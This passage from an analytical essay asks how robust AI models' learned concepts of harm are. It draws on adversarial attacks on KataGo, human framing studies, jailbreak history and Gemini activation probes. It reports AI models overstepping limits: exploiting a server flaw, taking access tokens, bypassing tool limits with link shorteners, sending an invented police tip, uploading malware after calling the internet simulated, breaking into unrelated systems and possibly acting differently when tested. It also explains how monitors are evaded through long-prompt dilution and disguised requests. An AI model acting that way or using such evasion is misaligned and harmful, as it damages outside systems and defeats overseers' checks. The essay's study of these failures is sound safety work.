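A more serious objection is that KataGo's goal never failed. It chose its moves to win throughout, and only its estimate of who was winning was wrong. On this view, the matches show a failure of competence, and a system with sound values could fail in the same way.

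The objection is right about KataGo, but KataGo's goal was safe for a reason that may not apply elsewhere. The rule for who wins is a few lines of hand-written code, and the network only predicts the result under that rule. Once the ring is captured, its prediction becomes correct. No one can write such a rule for harm, and as explained earlier, a system with a faulty concept of harm would judge the outcome by that same concept and would not detect the error. The Go results are strong evidence that learned concepts can stay brittle at superhuman skill, but they include no example of a learned final goal.

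Because of this difference, looking further ahead can help correct KataGo's errors but not those of a planner with a faulty concept of harm. More search made KataGo harder to beat because it brings the program closer to positions where the capture is obvious.

Another objection is that KataGo did not learn from its defeats while the adversary trained against it. The adversary needed about 500 million training steps to reliably beat a strongly superhuman KataGo. A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* imagined someone querying a perfect simulator of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times and finding a line of play that beats him. The commenter thought it borderline whether that person would really have beaten Carlsen.

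That is a fair point about comparing KataGo with human players, but it is little reassurance about AI. Wang and colleagues note that developers commonly deploy models with fixed weights, so anyone who can run a copy can attack a target that doesn't change. An agent's concept of harm is also fixed while its planner works on a single decision. The matches don't show whether a planner would exploit that fixed concept, which Turner doubts, because the program searching for KataGo's weaknesses was a separate one trained to make it lose. The matches are also compatible with Carlsmith's suggestion that a concept may only need to work in the situations a system will actually face, since KataGo kept beating everyone who played normally.

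### Images that sway human viewers

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether images altered to fool networks also fool people. Nobody can compute how a person's answer changes with each pixel, so they altered images to fool ten networks at once and hoped the same images would fool people. To each network they added a layer that blurred the image roughly as the eye does. For the main test, they changed each pixel by up to 32 brightness levels out of 255, which is four times the common cap mentioned earlier and enough for people to see.

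Thirty-eight people saw each image for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by a burst of random patterns, and then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. They made more mistakes on the altered images than when the same alteration was applied upside down, so the extra mistakes weren't just due to visual clutter. In another test, with changes of up to 40 levels, neither answer was right. The image might show an aeroplane altered so that the networks classified it as a dog, and viewers chose "dog" more often than chance. People with unlimited time generally identified the altered images correctly.

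Elsayed and colleagues offered two explanations for that last result. The brain has many feedback connections that the networks lack, and these may make people more robust when there is time to use them. Or people may be just as vulnerable, but to different images, which an attack on these networks can't find.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues removed the time limit and used smaller changes, of 2 to 16 brightness levels. They showed people two versions of the same picture, each altered towards a different class, and asked a question such as which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. With a change of only 2 levels, people chose the version altered towards the class they were asked about 52% of the time, against 50% by chance. A network that had not been used to build the attack did so 85.3%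 of the time. Averaged over all sizes of change, the human bias was about 6 percentage points. When people had to classify a single altered image, they made few mistakes even at 16 levels.

The evidence from more obviously strange images is mixed. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could often anticipate how a network would label patterns such as television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributed much of that agreement to educated guesses from features like colour, and found that agreement was close to chance after controlling for such factors. Those experiments tested whether people can match a network's label, so they don't undermine the evidence for the small biases that Veerabadran and colleagues measured in ordinary photographs.

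All of these attacks on people were designed against neural networks and then tried on people. In Go, the adversary trained against KataGo won 97.3% of games against it at 4,096 visits but only 6.1% against Leela Zero. Leela Zero still proved vulnerable when Pelrine attacked it by hand. A weak effect from a transferred attack is therefore poor evidence that people would resist an attack designed for them.

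### How far wording shifts moral judgements

Images of cats and dogs test perception, but wording can also affect moral judgement. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme will save 200, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72% of participants chose the certain one, but only 22% did when the same options were described in terms of deaths.

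Such effects are usually much smaller. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments with a total of 49,564 participants. It found an average effect of 0.50 standard deviations when different people judged the two wordings. Small experiments with weak results seemed to be missing from the literature, and correcting for this reduced the average to 0.22. If opinion is otherwise evenly divided, an effect of 0.22 means that about 54% of people favour an option under one wording and 46% under the other, while an effect of 0.50 means about 60% and 40%.

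The meta-analysis is large, but about 85% of its results came from the original disease problem and close variants, so it can't establish how far wording shifts judgements about other subjects, such as lying. Some critics also doubt that the two descriptions are equivalent, since "200 people will be saved" may suggest that others could be saved too.

These averages also don't show how many people change their minds. In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2016) used the difference between groups to estimate that wording leaves about 80% of moral intuitions unchanged. McDonald and colleagues object that this difference doesn't measure individual changes. If 60% approve under one wording and 40% under the other, anything from a fifth of people to all of them might answer differently. Finding the actual share requires giving both wordings to the same people,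 which Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did for four kinds of framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects*. The 19 articles in the meta-analysis that used this design also found a clear effect, so the effect does not disappear when people see both versions.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

People, then, pursue their values through concepts that irrelevant details can influence, and they usually manage well enough. The disease problem suggests that this is because wording affects close decisions without changing the goal. Both programmes save 200 people on average, and people want to save lives under either description. Nothing in these experiments suggests that rewording would make many people choose a programme that saved no one. This counts against the strong reading of the inheritance argument under ordinary conditions, since people still pursued the goal of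 saving lives even though their concept was imperfect.

But under ordinary conditions, people face only weak searches for inputs that mislead them. Fraudsters and propagandists look for misleading words and sometimes succeed, but they can make few attempts on any one person. Each viewer in the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues gave at most 950 answers. The Go adversary trained for 500 million steps. If each step had required only one answer from a person, at one per second without sleep, the training would have taken about 16 years.

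Copying makes the difference larger. An attacker can restart a copy of an AI system after every failed attempt, whereas a person remembers being deceived and may warn others. A trick that works on one copy will tend to work on every other copy, while differences between people may limit the damage. That protection is only partial, because even a 2-percentage-point shift in a million independent choices changes about 20,000 of them. Veerabadran and colleagues warn that someone could automate such manipulation, although they did not test whether it can change judgements like how trustworthy a politician looks.

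Attackers who have a network's weights can also work out precisely which changes to make to its input, but no one has that kind of access to a brain. Human values may therefore seem robust partly because nobody has been able to search them for flaws in the same way.

Developers could make AI systems more like people in some of these respects. Tseng and colleagues suggest programs that keep learning while an attacker probes them, which would deny the attacker a fixed target. Limiting the number of queries would also slow an attacker. Neither measure would do much about a system's own planner, which can query the system's concept of harm any number of times before anyone sees the plan.

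## What deployed systems show

Anyone can search for inputs that make a deployed chat model break its rules, and share the ones that work. People rarely face this kind of search. In 2026 developers also published several accounts of models breaking rules when nobody was attacking them.

### The long record of jailbreaks

*Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* uses the history of jailbreaks to test alignment by default, the optimistic view that capable models will absorb human values from their training data without much special effort. It argues that if this works for any value, it should work for the rule against helping people cause obvious and serious harm. The rule is simple and appears throughout human writing. Developers train models on it heavily and have strong commercial and legal reasons to make it hold. Yet whenever they have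 fixed one jailbreak, people have found others, often within days of a new release.

The essay considers only flagrant requests, such as one for a nerve-agent recipe, because failures on these have fewer alternative explanations. Nobody rewarded a model for supplying the recipe, so the training signal pointed the right way. The essay also assumes the model knows the request is bad. It concludes that training taught the model narrow substitutes for the rule against helping with such requests, which produce refusals on familiar requests and fail on unfamiliar ones.

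If a jailbroken model still knows that a request is harmful, the jailbreak is evidence about the link between its concept of harm and refusal, not about the concept. In small open models, harm judgements survived some jailbreaks and not others. A transcript from a commercial model doesn't show whether the judgement survived, and asking the model afterwards doesn't settle it, because the model may recognise the harm only when asked. The essay's case against alignment by default is stronger, because that view predicts good behaviour, and jailbreaks count against it whether the concept or its link to refusal failed. But the essay argues against a confident version of the view, and Wentworth gave the route he described in *Alignment By Default* only about a one in ten chance.

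One reply is that a model with sound values can still be wrong about the facts. A commenter compared this with *Ender's Game*, a novel in which a boy destroys a planet because adults have told him he is playing a simulation. Another commenter pointed out that many jailbreaks invent circumstances in which answering would be the right thing to do. Such a story could work only if the model has absorbed some moral system for it to appeal to.

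That is a good reply for those cases, but the same commenter gave a reason to limit it. Rewording a tuned jailbreak usually makes it much less effective. If the story alone had misled the model, a paraphrase should have worked nearly as well, so the exact wording must account for some of the effect, though outsiders can't tell how much.

This commenter also objected that a language model is not a single agent. It can simulate many characters, and some jailbreaks bring out a character other than the helpful assistant that developers trained. The assistant may then be well aligned but no longer be the one answering. On this view, whether a language model is aligned has no single answer, because it depends on the character. The essay's author replied that what matters is whether the whole system is safe, and that the claim of alignment by default must include both that training produces a good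 character and that this character stays in charge. The commenter agreed that the second part is false at present, at least against hostile inputs.

A change of character is another way for a goal to fail while its concept still works. The new character may recognise harm as well as the assistant did but not care about it. The answer alone isn't enough to tell a change of character from a weakened link within one character, and the two may be the same thing inside the network.

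The third reply concerns how hard bad inputs are to find. One commenter had cited a paper as proving that, for any behaviour a model might ever show, some prompt makes it almost certain, but withdrew this description after rereading the paper. Another answered that the existence of bad inputs proves little in any case, since every encrypted file has a key that opens it, and the file is protected because that key is hard to find.

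The effort needed to break a model is the right standard, but current models do poorly by it. Guessing a random 128-bit key takes around $10^{38}$ attempts, whereas one well-known jailbreaker could reportedly still break new models in well under an hour. Jailbreaks are also easier to search for, because a half-compliant answer helps an attacker decide what to try next, while a wrong key gives no hint about the right one. Automation is making the search easier still. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company met its goal of building an automated system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to look for them. Developers can use such a system to fix flaws before attackers find them, but attackers could build one too.

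That comparison tested classifiers that run alongside the model and screen for biological weapons content. As developers add such filters, a failed jailbreak reveals less about the model's own values, because a filter may have stopped it. A long period without a public jailbreak could mean that the model's concept of harm is robust, that the concept is weak but a filter blocks the attacks, or that nobody has searched hard enough.

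### Probes and monitors in use

Some of these filters read the model's activations directly. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind probes that Google now runs on its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe adds little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on other kinds, including prompts of up to about a million tokens.

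The simplest design scores every token and takes the average. For a prompt of $n$ tokens with activations $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and a probe direction $w$, the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j$$

Suppose the probe scores each attack token 10 and each ordinary token −1, and flags any prompt whose average score is above zero. A 100-token attack averages 10 by itself. In an otherwise ordinary prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is almost −1, so the probe misses the attack.

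Taking the highest score instead avoids this dilution but causes false alarms. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of a spuriously high score, independently of the others, a 1,000-token prompt sets off the alarm about 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt about 59% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to a planner that compares many plans. Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise that takes the highest weighted average over any ten neighbouring tokens.

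| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Probe, highest-scoring tokens | 8.4% | 0% | 44.0% | 3.9% |
| Probe, best ten-token average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

The failure on long prompts is a case of distributional brittleness, caused by the readout. Probes trained without long prompts could detect the attacks once they combined the token scores differently, so the information was still in the activations. Training a probe on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

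The disguised attacks are harder to interpret. Another Gemini model had rewritten each harmful request to hide its purpose, and an automated check confirmed that the resulting answers were harmful. The selected probe still flagged about 58% of these requests, but only 6.7% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks, so it wasn't just reacting to the topic. For the flagged requests, the activations apparently contained a sign of the attack that did not lead to a refusal. For the other 42%, the model may not have represented the attack, or may have represented it in a way the probe hadn't learned to detect. Retraining probes on disguised requests could help distinguish these two possibilities.

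The miss rates also depend on where developers set the threshold. Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks, because real attacks are very rare. A lower threshold would catch more attacks. The researchers reduced the overall error further by sending prompts whose probe scores were uncertain, about 8% of the total, to a language model. But they say none of their techniques greatly reduces the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

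A probe detects only what its developers trained it to detect. Anthropic also uses tools that turn activations into ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. However, training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so a description that helps reconstruct an activation can still contain false statements.

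Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritizes monitors that inspect activations directly. Reading a model's answers and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. If a monitor based on text descriptions of activations misses something, the model may lack the relevant concept, or the text may describe the concept poorly.

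### When something blocks the task

A model can break a rule without a hostile user. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models took actions nobody had asked for on real websites. The company considers the impact minimal. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the company attributes most of the behaviour to persistence, meaning that when Claude couldn't finish a task as given, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping.

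Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool and exploited a flaw it found in the server's software to run the calculations anyway. Claude Mythos 5 took access tokens from a local government's property map and used them to reach data that normally required a fee. Several models used link-shortening services to get around a length limit in their web tool, although the limit was there to block unwanted actions.

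An obstacle can make a model much more likely to break a rule it has slightly misunderstood. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to finish a task. The rule permits 990 and forbids 10, but the model wrongly classifies one of the 10 as permitted. If it chooses at random among the 991 that look permitted, it breaks the rule about 0.1% of the time. Now suppose a server error blocks all 990 permitted ways. The only remaining way that looks permitted is the one it misclassified, so a model that keeps looking will eventually take it. Nobody chose the situation to cause a failure, and the model isn't searching for flaws in its values, something Turner thought a sensible agent would avoid doing.

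The October cases are consistent with this account but don't establish it, because the same actions could have two different causes. A model that used a link shortener may have thought of the length limit as a technical nuisance, which would mean it didn't fully understand the rule. Or it may have understood the limit's purpose but given the task more weight.

Other cases in the report had different causes. In one evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. It may have understood the instruction perfectly but wrongly predicted how the website would behave. The same model also sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal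 information, but not submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample content and didn't mean to deceive anyone. If so, the model either didn't connect the form with real detectives or didn't count a false tip as harmful, and the published account doesn't establish which.

### A model that called the internet a simulation

The best evidence on task pressure comes from more serious incidents, because investigators replayed them with changes. In an assessment published in September 2026, Anthropic examined cybersecurity exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of data. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems, probably all security scanners, installed it. The model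 wrote in its reasoning that doing this to the real repository would be wrong, then decided that the repository was simulated.

After further tests, Anthropic withdrew its July conclusion, which was roughly that the model had a sound concept of harm but a false belief about the facts, like the boy in *Ender's Game*. Investigators had shown separate copies of the model each piece of evidence out of context, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions.

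The model's beliefs also seemed to have little effect on what it did. Investigators restarted the run just before the model committed to the upload and added signs that the network was real. The model then said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it took unauthorised actions in about 45% of replays with or without the added signs. Only an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet reliably stopped the upload, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to do it in 22% of replays.

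Reminders of which systems were in scope had a similar weakness. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when three turns of its own work followed the reminder. The same rule was in its context in both cases but affected its actions less as it kept working, so a better understanding of the rule would probably not have prevented the drop.

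Another model in the same investigation lost its target when a machine shut down, then broke into unrelated systems. When Anthropic added an instruction that let the model end a broken task without penalty, it gave up within four turns in every replay from the point where the target disappeared. The instruction made stopping acceptable but taught the model nothing about harm, which suggests that pressure to finish was a large part of why it broke into other systems.

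Even with full access to the models, Anthropic could not establish what Mythos 5 believed. In 19% of the actions where its reasoning mentioned a simulation, text descriptions of its activations suggested that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool that generates the descriptions can invent things. One of the company's monitors, which read the model's written reasoning, would have missed the incident because that reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Outsiders can usually see only the model's actions and perhaps its written reasoning.

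These failures were rare overall but common under certain conditions. A search of about 481 million transcripts found four incidents of this severity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of a separate cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), with internet access deliberately switched on and safeguards off. A model can therefore have a low average failure rate and still have a large weakness in situations where it has run out of permitted options. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* also lists intrusions in 2026 by models from three other companies, OpenAI, Google and Meta.

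Training may have created some of this behaviour directly. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic is fixing or removing training environments that rewarded models for working around tool restrictions. A model trained in them could have a clear concept of a restriction and still have learned to get around it. A more robust concept would not fix this, because the fault would be in what the model had learned to pursue. However, Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of its biased reasoning and found no single cause.

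In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested. The improvement should carry over to real use if training caused it, but may not if test detection did. Further tests of the same kind couldn't distinguish these explanations, because behaviour would look equally good under either.
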